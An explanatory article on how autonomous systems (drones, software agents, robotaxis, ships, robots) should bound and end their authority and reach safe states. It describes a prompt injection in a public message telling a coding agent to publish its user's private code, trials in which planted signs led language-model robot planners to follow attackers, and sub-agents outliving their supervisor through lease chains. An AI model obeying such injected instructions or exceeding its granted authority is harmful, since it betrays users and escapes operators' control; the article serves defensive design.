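A few lines of arithmetic can find the recoverable states for a drone and a straight boundary. For a robot arm, or several drones that might collide, the calculation can be too slow to repeat many times a second. Engineers can save time by calculating a smaller region known to be safe, but the switch then interrupts the main controller more often than necessary.

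*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts current methods into three groups. Some use formulas prepared in advance, which leave little to compute during operation. Others prove that each command is safe as it arrives. The rest store a fixed safe region worked out during design.

The need to verify the backup is another difficulty. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that verification with checks during operation, so the backup can be a neural network or another controller that works well but is hard to verify. They proved that the design is safe and applied it to groups of robots and groups of F-16 aircraft. In the aircraft case, neural networks avoided collisions even though they sometimes produced unsafe commands.

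This approach relies on always having a safe plan stored. The system accepts a new plan only after checking it, and if the check fails or takes too long, it follows the last plan that passed. For the bridge drone, the stored plan might be a route home from its present position. The plan also has to be within the drone's authority. A route across a neighbour's land might pass every safety check even though the operator had no right to approve it.

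### Elastic least privilege

A software agent has no braking distance, but its authority can be too broad for what it is doing. The principle of least privilege is that a system should have only the permissions it needs for its job. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose letting an agent's authority expand when a task needs it and shrink back automatically. Their design has three levels:

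- The baseline is the small amount of authority that the agent always has.
- The envelope, set by the owner, is the most it may have without a change of policy.
- The ceiling, set by the organisation's security staff, rules out certain actions and combinations altogether.

The envelope applies while someone is still granting the agent authority. When that authority expires, the agent returns to its baseline, which then serves as its operational envelope.

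The agent leases every permission above the baseline, and more powerful permissions have shorter leases. Each kind of action has a weight w, such as 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. A lease lasts at most 60/w minutes, which is 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. An agent that takes both leases at once can therefore read files for 40 minutes after it loses the ability to change them.

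For every minute that the agent has extra authority, it also draws on a budget that refills steadily up to a maximum. The deduction per minute is the total weight of the extra permissions, multiplied by a factor that depends on how close the agent is to the ceiling. Repeated requests increase the deduction further.

The ceiling forbids combining three things in one session: content from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or make external changes. The factor is 1.5 when a session has one of these and 3 when it has two, and the system always refuses the third. An agent that has read private data stays marked as having done so until its session ends, even if it has given up the permission, because it may still retain the data.

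The paper gives the example of a programming agent asked to repair a failing build in a public code repository. Its budget holds 600 units and gains 5 a minute. The agent reads the code for 6 minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then reads and writes for another 6 minutes at 14 units a minute, and then gives up both permissions. The job uses 93 units. Taking both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would have used 240.

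In another example, a hidden instruction in a public message tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories, but the ceiling stops it from publishing anything. Its remaining budget is too small for a ninth repository and reaches zero about ten minutes later. All eight permissions end at once, at least 42 minutes before their leases would have run out.

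Authority returns to the baseline when a lease expires, when the agent gives up a permission, or when the budget is empty. The component that issues credentials enforces this, so it works even if the agent ignores the budget. Over any period, an agent's extra authority, measured as weight multiplied by minutes, can't exceed the budget at the start plus any additions during the period. With the figures above and no extra credit from the owner, the limit for an hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units, enough to read 15 repositories for the whole hour. The true figure would be lower near the ceiling, where each permission uses more of the budget.

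Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an agent's authority does not limit the harm it can do. An agent with an hour of authority needs only seconds to disclose a secret. They recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one. The guarantees also assume that the agent has no other route to the data, that sensitive data is labelled correctly, and that credentials stop working promptly.

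Elastic least privilege is a proposal without field results. Both examples come from a short simulation with illustrative figures, and the paper leaves open whether agents would respond to the costs. There is reason to doubt that they would unprompted. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The automatic return to the baseline happens however agents respond to the costs, but it could interrupt an agent halfway through a change, so an owner would need to leave enough authority in the baseline for the agent to clean up.

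### Weapons that lose contact

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons that can choose their own targets to complete an engagement within a timeframe and geographic area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If a weapon can't do this, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive gives no figures for either limit, so commanders have to set them for each operation.

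A weapon that has lost its link can't get further input, so it would have to end the engagement when it reached its limits. The directive does not require it to stop as soon as the link fails. An autonomous weapon could go on selecting targets without contact if its design and approval allowed this and it stayed within the time, area and other limits its commander intended.

In the previous edition of the directive, issued in 2012, the Department of Defense required that if communications were degraded or lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition has no such clause. It mentions communications degradation only in its definition of failure, in a list of possible causes. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that this list was repeated from the earlier edition. The directive requires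 designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but states that this does not mean never engaging targets.

The 2023 edition of the directive keeps much of the old rule in its definitions. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A mode for choosing new targets after a lost link would be autonomous, and a weapon with such a mode would generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although the directive exempts some defensive and non-lethal systems. A substantial change in an approved weapon's intended targets can also require a new review.

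These rules may change soon. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a Thousand Cuts"), a Russian-language news report drawing on the Washington Post, says no new edition had appeared by the end of September.

An operational envelope for a weapon needs to limit targets as well as area. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) describes a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July. According to a New York Times investigation it cites, operators directed the drone to the petrol station, and onboard software then chose the exact target, believed to be propane tanks. If that account is right, a limit on area alone would still have left the choice of target to the software.

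### Limits in the wrong place

The person who sets an envelope can easily make it too wide by copying the system's existing permissions, which are often far more than it uses. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's study of cloud services in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated jobs on the code-hosting site GitHub had more permission than they needed. An operator can get a better starting point from a log of what the system did on earlier runs.

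An envelope can also be so narrow that the system can't reach safety without leaving it. Suppose the operator draws a 60 m zone around the bridge and forgets to include the route home. The drone can't cross the boundary to return to base, so it hovers beside the bridge until its battery runs out. In Simplex terms, it has no recoverable state, because it will eventually crash from any permitted position. Planning software could catch this mistake before take-off by checking that the drone can reach a landing place from every point in the zone without breaking any limit.

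### Small steps that add up

Actions that are each within the limits can still add up to serious harm. Suppose a customer-service agent may issue refunds of up to £50 each after its grant lapses. If someone tricks it into issuing two £50 refunds a minute, it pays out £48,000 in eight hours overnight without breaking its limit.

A limit on the total prevents this. If the agent may refund no more than £500 before somebody renews its authority, it can lose at most £500. But a company that runs ten copies of the agent could still lose £5,000 unless they share one allowance. Parkinson and colleagues deal with a similar problem by making an agent share one budget with any other agents it starts.

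Totals don't catch harmful combinations, such as reading one private file and posting it in one public message. The ceiling in elastic least privilege does, but it also stops an agent that has handled both private data and untrusted content from publishing anything, even when its user wants it to. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that an owner approve such cases one at a time.

### Changes inside the envelope

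The operator sets the limits for the conditions expected at take-off. If a tailwind picks up and halves the drone's braking to 2 m/s², its stopping distance from 10 m/s rises from 17.5 m to 30 m. A decision module that still uses the old figure will switch too late, and the drone will cross its geofence even though every part works as designed.

The operator can assume the worst wind and keep the drone 30 m from the boundary on every flight, but this wastes space on calm days. The alternative is to measure the conditions and adjust the margin. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes a method of this second kind, which uses regions that engineers identified at the design stage to build a safe region for the current context during operation. The method works only for changes that the engineers expected and the system can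 sense.

The risk of continuing can rise even when the system's own movement doesn't change. If people gather under the bridge to watch the drone, a crash would do much more harm, though the drone's braking distance is the same. An operator could make an empty riverbank a condition of the envelope and end it early if the drone's camera detects people. If the drone couldn't detect them, a shorter envelope would at least reduce the time they were at risk.

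### Envelopes without an end

An envelope without a time limit can become permanent permission. The baseline in elastic least privilege has no expiry time. In the paper's example, the agent can always read the public messages of two code repositories, which does little harm. But a company that put its customer files in the baseline would leave them open to the agent indefinitely. The design includes a periodic review that proposes removing baseline permissions the agent hasn't used, but it wouldn't propose removing a permission the agent uses every day for a purpose nobody wants any more.

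An envelope with a time limit can still fail to end if the count starts again. For example, the drone's computer might restart after five minutes and begin a new six-minute count. To prevent this, the drone can store the end time where a restart won't erase it, or end the envelope if it restarts without a valid lease. The number of envelopes also needs a limit. If the drone gets another six minutes each time a brief renewal lapses, a poor link could keep it at the bridge much longer than the operator intended.

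### Narrowing the envelope over time

An authoriser can reduce what the system may do in stages. Suppose the drone has four piers left to photograph and needs a minute for each:

| Time since the lapse | What the drone may do |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 minutes | Photograph any pier, staying within 60 m of the bridge |
| 2 to 4 minutes | Finish a pier it has already started, staying within 30 m of the bridge |
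| 4 to 6 minutes | Fly home and land |

The envelope ends with the last stage, and the smaller zone frees some of the airspace for others. Narrowing also reduces the time in which conditions can change. If an unsafe condition, such as a crowd under the bridge, arises at random about once an hour, the chance of it arising is 6.4% in the first 4 minutes and 3.3% in the first 2. Narrowing helps less when the operator has drawn a limit in the wrong place, because the drone may reach that place in the first minute.

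The main drawback is unfinished work. The drone could photograph all four piers in the full four minutes, but under the staged limits it finishes two and has to come back for the others. That takes another 160 seconds of flying as well as the two minutes of photography. The extra trip has its own risks, which may be greater than those of staying for two more minutes.

Each stage also adds design and testing work. When the boundary moves in from 60 m to 30 m, a drone hovering at the outer edge is suddenly outside the envelope without having moved. Starting from rest, with the same half-second delay and an acceleration of 4 m/s² up to 10 m/s, it needs 4.75 seconds to reach the new boundary. The decision module therefore has to check upcoming limits as well as current ones.

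### Finishing the current batch

Suppose the migration agent has moved 1.2 million records and has just started another batch of 10,000 when its grant expires. Its operator has given it an envelope that allows it only to finish that batch.

The batch takes 6 seconds, so the 12-second time limit allows for some network delay. The gate accepts only writes that carry the current batch's number, and refuses the next batch even if there is time left. The new database then contains 1.21 million complete records, and nobody has to work out which part of a batch arrived. The envelope also has to include permission to release the database lock.

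If the mapping has the fault that puts a wrong address on 2% of records, finishing the batch adds about 200 wrong addresses, which cost £1,000, compared with £80,000 if the system finishes the job. If the operator only forgot to renew, stopping after the batch still costs the company £3,000 in lost orders. With these figures, stopping after the batch is better than finishing the job if the chance of a fault is above about 3.7%. The threshold for stopping at once was 3.6%, so the small envelope has almost the same advantages and drawbacks as an immediate stop, except that it avoids leaving a batch half-written.

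Two measures can prevent even those 200 errors. For an ordinary expiry, the gate can block new batches when less than 12 seconds of the lease remain, so that no batch is unfinished when the lease ends. A revocation can arrive at any moment, but many databases can undo all of an unfinished batch. With such a database, the operator could permit the agent to undo the batch instead of completing it.

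Smaller batches also reduce the harm, but they slow the job down. Suppose the gate needs a tenth of a second to check each batch:

| Records in a batch | Time to finish a batch | Wrong addresses added if the mapping is faulty | Time that the checks add to the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60 seconds | 2,000 | 2 seconds |
| 10,000 | 6 seconds | 200 | 20 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.6 seconds | 20 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
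| 100 | 0.06 seconds | 2 | 33 minutes 20 seconds |

Cutting the batch size from 100,000 records to 10,000 adds 18 seconds to the job and prevents up to 1,800 wrong addresses. Cutting it again to 1,000 prevents only 180 more and adds three minutes in which the company can't take orders. At £50 a minute, those three minutes cost £150 on every migration, while the 180 addresses cost £900 only if a fault occurs and the grant lapses partway through. The 1,000-record batch is therefore worth using only if both happen in more than about one migration in six.

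## Moving to a local safe state

An operational envelope eventually expires, and the system then needs a safe state it can remain in. Engineers have to choose this state beforehand, because an action that makes one machine safe can make another dangerous.

### Four tests of a safe state

A safe state has to pass four tests:

- Reachable: the system can get there from where it is now, with the energy, time and working parts it has left.
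- Holdable: the system can stay there without help for as long as help may take to arrive.
- Low risk to others: the system does not endanger people nearby, including people who arrive later.
- Possible to leave: someone can return the system to work, or take it away, without creating a new danger.

Stopping is the obvious candidate, but whether it passes depends on the machine and its surroundings:

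| Machine | Reachable | Holdable | Low risk to others | Possible to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm behind a fence | Yes, within a second or so | Yes, brakes hold it without power | Yes, if it is not pressing on anyone | Yes, after staff check the area |
| Airliner in flight | No, it needs forward speed to stay up | No | No | No |
| Car in a parking bay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car in the middle lane of a motorway | Yes | Yes, until someone hits it | No | Only if it can rejoin fast traffic or a crew can reach it |

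Even a factory arm needs the right kind of stop, and the machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 describes three. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, a category 1 stop slows the machine under control before cutting the power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine stops. An arm swinging a heavy part may need a category 1 stop to avoid throwing it. If the arm has pinned someone against a bench, it has to release them before its brakes lock.

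How dangerous it is for the car to stop depends on the speed of the traffic behind it. A driver doing 50 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 37 m to stop. At 100 km/h, the same driver needs 106 m. If a bend hides the stopped car until the driver is 80 m away, only the slower driver can stop in time.

Hovering is a safe state for the bridge-inspection drone only while it has enough battery to get home. The battery is at 35% and drains by 2.5 percentage points a minute, and the flight home uses 3.3 points. If the operator wants 10 points in reserve, the drone can hover for (35 − 3.3 − 10) ÷ 2.5, or about 8.7 minutes, before it must leave. Allowing for a 40-second landing reduces this to 8 minutes, and a headwind that doubles the flight time home reduces it further, to about 6.7 minutes. The drone therefore has to keep recalculating its departure time while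 it waits.

Landing on the riverbank would let the drone stay for days, but someone would have to collect it, and there might be people below. An operator could instead have the drone hover while it waits for a renewal and, if none comes, fly home while it still has enough charge.

### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the safe state is called the minimal risk condition. The engineering standards body SAE International defines it in J3016, its vocabulary for automated driving, as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Trips that "should not" continue could include those in a car with no faults whose authority has lapsed. The driving that gets the car to this condition is called the minimal risk manoeuvre.

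J3016 also sets out who has to respond when the automated system can't carry on. At level 3, the system may prompt a person in the car to take over. At levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This can mean stopping in the current lane, pulling out of traffic or returning to a depot. A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway can therefore meet the definition while endangering other people.

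UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can keep to a lane by themselves but may ask their driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the fallback works as follows:

1. The car asks the driver to take over and keeps driving.
2. After at least 10 seconds without a response, it starts the manoeuvre and turns on its hazard lights.
3. It slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and stops. The original rules kept it in its lane, but later amendments allow suitably equipped cars to change lanes.

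The amended regulation allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 361 m during the 10 seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s², so it covers more than half a kilometre after it first signals for help. After a severe fault, the car may start the manoeuvre without waiting.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online register of vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put their entry into force about a month after adoption. The forum adopted the rules under two international agreements. The January date fits the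 1958 agreement, which gives countries six months to object to a new regulation, so Regulation No. 157 is probably still the one in force under that agreement.

Drafts of the new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which better describes a car that has stopped in a live lane. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted in April 2026 that the draft would require manufacturers to report failures to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not cases in which a vehicle reached one in an unsafe place. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place. The adopted text may differ, because GlobalAutoRegs records further changes to the fallback requirements in June.

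### The Wuhan and Cruise incidents

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* describes one passenger whose screen said staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger made an SOS call but was only promised help again, so they opened the door and left. Police reported no injuries.

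The cars stopped and stayed where they were without difficulty. But those on the ring road put their passengers and other drivers at risk, and Baidu did not get staff to every car promptly. Pulling off the road first would have reduced both problems, if the cars could still drive.

A robotaxi caused harm by trying to pull over in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of the robotaxi, which was operated by General Motors subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misread the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision.

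Some of the Wuhan cars probably needed to move, while the Cruise car needed to stay still. A rule of always pulling over to the roadside, or of always stopping at once, would therefore fail in one of the two cases. Before a stationary car moves, it has to confirm that its path and the space underneath it are clear. If a collision has made its sensors unreliable, it should stay still and call for help, unless staying creates a more immediate danger.

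Neither incident appears to have begun with a lapse of authority. Wuhan police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it, and Cruise still had its driverless permits at the time of the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended them on 24 October, with immediate effect. The faults are still relevant because a car whose permission ended during a trip could use the same manoeuvre and make the same mistakes.

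### Safe mode in space

A spacecraft in safe mode stops its scientific work and keeps only essential equipment running. If it uses solar power, it turns its panels towards the Sun. It then listens for commands, usually through a wide-angle antenna. Either an onboard fault detector or a command-loss timer can trigger safe mode.

Moving to a local safe state works unusually well in open space, because nobody is nearby and a craft with enough power can wait for months. Reaching that state can still endanger the craft. NASA lost contact with STEREO Behind after a test of its automatic reset.

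A spacecraft usually needs people on the ground to bring it out of safe mode. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto, because its main computer was overloaded. Signals took about four and a half hours each way, and normal work resumed on 7 July. The same interruption during the flyby would have prevented many of the mission's closest observations.

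Stopping is the wrong response during some manoeuvres. A spacecraft that shuts down its engine while entering orbit around a planet may fly past instead. For those few minutes or hours, engineers may program it to switch to backup equipment and continue the burn.

### Autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has adopted a safety code for autonomous ships. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the code is non-mandatory, took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says the organisation expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

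The code, in Annex 16 of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), distinguishes several conditions:

| Term in the code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | Something has departed from normal, but the ship as a whole can stay within its operating limits | One of two radars fails |
| Fallback state | A state chosen in advance, which the ship enters when it can't stay within those limits | Both radars fail, and the ship anchors |
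| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its limits and not in a fallback state, in a way that could directly cause an accident | Both radars fail in fog, and the ship sails on |

A fallback response includes entering the fallback state, staying there safely and eventually recovering from it. Designers have to define the response in advance in a form they can test. On an autonomous ship, the response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea, and the power supply must be able to sustain the fallback state. If the ship goes outside its limits in a way that no fallback state covers, its operators activate a contingency plan.

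IMO also says that a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. For example, the code requires that a ship can drop anchor automatically or by remote control in a fallback state, but an anchor is no use in water 3,000 m deep. A ship drifting at 1 knot towards a coast 12 nautical miles away has 12 hours before it runs aground. It can wait for help at first, but it needs another option if nobody arrives.

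The code's "operational envelope" describes what a ship can do and the conditions in which it can do it. A ship whose permission expires on a calm day may still be within these limits, so the expiry alone would not trigger a fallback state. An owner who wanted expiry to trigger one would have to add that condition.

The code's security rules come closer to addressing a lapse of authority. If an attacker compromises the remote centre that controls a ship, the commands may no longer come from anyone entitled to give them. A separate mechanism should then cut off the centre's communications and control. Unless someone can take control from another location, such as the ship itself, the ship enters a fallback state and remains in it until it can connect securely to a trustworthy centre. The original centre may reconnect only after someone confirms it is secure.

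### Permission to reach safety

A system usually has to act to reach a safe state, so its permission to take those actions must last longer than its permission to do the task. If a regulator suspended a robotaxi's permit during a trip and banned all further driving, the car would not be allowed to pull off the road.

If the task grant ends at time T and the system needs up to D minutes to reach safety, the permission to reach safety must last at least until T + D. The drone needs two minutes to fly home and land, so D is at least 2.

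But D is only an estimate. If a headwind delays the drone by 30 seconds, a strict two-minute limit would end its permission during the landing. The permission should therefore end when the drone has landed and stopped its motors. The operator can prevent misuse by limiting the drone to actions that bring it closer to safety. For example, the gate could allow it to fly towards its base and land but block detours and photographs.

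The system also needs permission to hold the safe state until someone takes charge. An anchored ship, for example, still has to run its lights and keep watch. A revocation should leave this permission in place as well. If the usual safe state is no longer suitable, for instance because of a fire at the drone's base, the authoriser can name another one.

### Emergency actions in AuthGuard-R

AuthGuard-R, the robot design by Chepuri and Srivastava, separates permission for ordinary mission actions from permission for emergency actions. For mission actions, the gate fails closed, which means it refuses any action it can't confirm is authorised. This includes cases where the mission has expired, the signature is invalid, information is missing or the gate itself has an error. A small set of emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and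 asking a human for help, can remain available under a separate policy with narrow conditions for each.

If the gate crashes, the robot must never carry out the language model's unchecked commands, so Chepuri and Srivastava recommend making the gate a mandatory part of the path to the motors. But a crashed gate can't approve the emergency actions either. A designer could have a separate, simpler controller detect the crash and carry out those actions without the gate's approval.

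The preliminary trials tested the gate's refusals with 240 live attacks. In each, an attacker used a planted sign, recording or other message to try to change a robot's mission, for example by giving it a new destination. One of two language models generated the robot's plans, and the attacker's text was either fixed or revised in response to the model's answers.

| Model and attack | Attempts in which the model followed the attacker | Unauthorised actions that the gate refused |
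|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed text | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, revised text | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed text | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, revised text | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The gate refused all 109 unauthorised actions. If the trials were independent, this would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7%, but many repeated the same attack, so they provide less evidence than 109 independent trials would. In a separate test, the gate and a safety check together accepted all seven legitimate actions. A system that wrongly refused 35% of such actions would still accept seven in a row about one time in 20.

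The trials did not use a simulator or a working robot, and none of the live attacks involved an expired mission. Chepuri and Srivastava did not test the emergency actions, so the results do not show whether a robot could reach safety after its authority expired.

An early run exposed a weakness in the policy for one likely emergency action, returning to base. The operator had meant to allow it only when the robot's battery was low, but the written policy left out that condition. When an attack led the model to propose returning, the gate allowed it. After the researchers added the condition, the gate refused the same action. Emergency permissions therefore need the same careful limits as ordinary ones, especially since they remain available after the others have expired.

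### Rollback and compensating actions

Software usually reaches a safe state by making its data consistent and releasing anything that blocks other programs. If the work is still inside a database transaction (a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all), the database can roll it back, which restores the data to their state before the transaction began.

A rollback can't undo changes that the system has already made final or that happened elsewhere, such as a payment. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas for long jobs that make such changes. A saga divides the job into steps and gives each step a compensating action that reverses its effect as far as possible. If the job stops after step 3, the system compensates for step 3, then step 2, then step 1.

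An agent might have booked a flight and a hotel for a customer and be about to hire a car when its grant expires. If cancelling the flight costs £60 and the customer only forgot to renew the grant, leaving both bookings in place is safer than cancelling the hotel and then the flight. The agent could keep the bookings until shortly before the deadline for free hotel cancellation, which gives the customer time to decide.

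Compensating actions need their own permission, since an agent allowed to pay suppliers may not be allowed to issue refunds. The grant should therefore list the compensating actions that stay available after it lapses, and the system should make each one safe to repeat. For example, if an agent sends a refund request and gets no reply, a unique reference number lets it try again without refunding the customer twice. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file, can't be compensated for, so an agent should not start them shortly before its grant expires.

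### The half-moved database

With 1.2 million of 2 million customer records moved, the migration agent's safe state depends on what it did with the originals.

If the agent has only copied the records, the old database is still complete. The agent can reach safety in a few seconds:

1. Stop sending batches and let the database roll back any unfinished one.
2. Mark the new database as incomplete, so that no other program uses it.
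3. Check that the company's ordering system still uses the old database.
4. Record the last finished batch.
5. Release the lock on the old database.

The company can then take orders for as long as it likes without the agent, but the copies go out of date. If customers change 50 records a minute, up to 3,000 will have changed after an hour. The agent could recopy them in less than 2 seconds if the old database has kept a list of changes. Without that list, the agent may have to start again and repeat 12 minutes of work.

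If the agent deleted each batch from the old database after copying it, neither database is complete. Moving 1.2 million records back takes 12 minutes, while finishing the job takes 8. If the grant lapses m minutes into this 20-minute job, moving the records back takes m minutes and finishing takes 20 − m, so moving them back is slower after the halfway point.

Reversing the migration may also fail to restore the data. If the mapping was faulty, moving the records back would copy 24,000 wrong addresses into the old database unless the agent had saved the originals. The agent would also need permission to write to the old database, which a grant for the migration might not include.

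The company can avoid this by copying everything first and deleting the originals later under a separate grant. If it has no room for two full copies, it could prepare a directory that records which database holds each customer's records. The ordering system could then use both databases, and the agent could stop between any two batches without blocking orders.

### Releasing locks and stopping sub-agents

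A lock can remain in place indefinitely if the agent holding it crashes. A lock that expires automatically prevents this, but the agent may only be paused and may resume writing after the lock expires. The database can reject these late writes if each new lock carries a higher number, just as renewals carry higher numbers to prevent replays.

An agent that has started sub-agents must stop them before it releases a lock. Otherwise a sub-agent could change a record while the ordering system is using it. The supervisor should stop launching new sub-agents, then tell the existing ones to finish or undo their current step. It should release the lock only after each has confirmed it has stopped. If one doesn't respond, the gate can cancel its credentials.

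A sub-agent is orphaned if it keeps running after its supervisor has gone. Leases can stop orphans without a message, but only if their lengths are set correctly. Suppose each agent in a chain holds a 60-second lease that the agent above it renews, and the supervisor's authority ends just after it renews a sub-agent's lease. The sub-agent can keep working for almost 60 seconds and can renew the next agent's lease at the last moment. That agent can then keep working until almost two minutes after the supervisor's authority ended, and the agent below it until almost three.

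To remove this delay, each sub-agent's lease should end no later than its supervisor's. This handles expiry but not revocation, because when a supervisor's authority is withdrawn, a lease it gave a sub-agent may still have 50 seconds left. The gate therefore has to cancel the sub-agents' leases at the same time.

An operator can move only the agents it controls to a safe state. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those shared by several organisations, where none can control the whole system alone. If a travel company's agent has asked a hotel's agent to arrange a room, the travel company can withdraw the request but can't shut down the hotel's agent. The two companies need to agree beforehand on how to cancel work and confirm that it has stopped.

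### Stops that an attacker provokes

An attacker can stop a system at will by triggering its safe state. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars were right to treat an object on the bonnet as a reason not to drive, but this let anyone with a cone block a lane. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a similar attack on robots, in which repeated false warnings keep a robot stopped without making it do anything physically unsafe.

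If each false warning stops a delivery robot for five minutes, 12 warnings an hour are enough to prevent all its work. The robot could instead pause briefly and check the warning against other sensors. If it reads a "fire ahead" sign, for example, it could check its smoke and heat sensors before deciding whether to stay still for longer. An attacker would then have to cause false readings on several sensors, but a real fire that those sensors missed would be more dangerous.

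The choice of safe state can also help an attacker steal the machine. If a drone always lands where it loses its link, a thief can jam the radio over an empty field and wait below. Flying to a chosen landing place makes this harder, as long as the drone can navigate without the jammed signals.

Requiring a signature on every stop command would prevent some attacks, but it could also prevent a bystander from stopping a robot that has trapped someone. Factories therefore let anyone press an emergency stop button but control who may restart the machine. This works less well where stopping is itself dangerous. For example, if a passenger presses the stop button in a car on a motorway, the car should find a safer place before it stops.

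### Many machines stopping at once

A state that is safe for one machine may be unsafe when many enter it at once. One robotaxi stopped at the roadside leaves room for other traffic, but a hundred could block an ambulance. An event outside the fleet can also cause many vehicles to stop together, as when a power cut halted many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025.

A recovery team large enough to handle separate faults may be far too small for a shared one. Suppose each of 100 cars needs help once in every 500 hours of driving. The fleet produces one call every five hours, and five crews that take half an hour per car can easily keep up. If all 100 cars stop at once, the crews can clear only 10 an hour, so the last passenger waits 10 hours.

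Operators can reduce how many cars stop at once by installing new software on a few cars at a time and giving leases different expiry times. Staggered leases help only a little in a long outage. If 100 ten-minute leases expire evenly over ten minutes, ten cars still stop every minute. Enabling each car to leave busy roads without contacting the central service helps more, because the cars are then less dangerous while stopped.

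Returning home has a similar limit. Suppose several drones are inspecting the same bridge and all head for the same landing pad when their grants expire. Each arrives with about 31.7% of its battery and takes 40 seconds to land, and every drone still in the air uses 2.5 percentage points a minute. After 13 landings, 8 minutes and 40 seconds have passed and the last drone is down to its 10-point reserve. A fourteenth would have to use its reserve, so the operator needs a second landing pad before sending up more than 13.

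## Deferring to a control-plane authority

After a system reaches a safe state, someone or something must still decide what happens next. The operator can leave that decision to the control plane, a term from networking. Jain (2018) distinguishes the data plane, which forwards users' packets, from the control plane, which makes the routing tables and sets the policies for handling packets. In a drone fleet, the drones do the inspecting, and the server that issues their leases belongs to the control plane.

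### What an agent gains by asking

Suppose a company has 500 inspection drones, and the police close the airspace around one bridge. The drone there has a grant written an hour earlier, which doesn't mention the closure. If it checks with the control plane before photographing each pier, the answer is based on what the company knows now. The company only has to change one rule on its server, and no drone keeps using an old copy. A pier takes about a minute, so revocation reaches the drone within a minute or so, while a drone relying on a ten-minute lease might continue for ten.

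Deferring is simple if the drone can reach the control plane when its lease expires. The drone reports its position, battery level and remaining work. The control plane then renews the lease, refuses, or gives a different order, such as to land at another base. But often the lease has expired because the drone couldn't reach the control plane. In that case it can't receive orders either, so it needs a rule, set in advance, for how to act without them.

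### Fail closed, fail open and fail static

A system that fails closed refuses every action when it can't reach the authority. A system that fails open allows every action, and one that fails static keeps its last known settings. An electronic lock on a hospital door, which normally checks each card with a central server, could follow any of these rules:

| Rule | What the lock does without the server | Main danger |
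|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | It refuses every card. | A nurse can't reach a patient. |
| Fail open | It lets everyone in. | A thief walks in. |
| Fail static | It accepts the cards that were valid at last contact. | Someone dismissed that morning still gets in. |

The hospital can choose a different rule for each door. It might let a ward door fail open and make the drug store fail closed. It can also set a time limit, so that the ward door accepts yesterday's cards for an hour and then admits only staff with a metal key.

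### Network switches without a controller

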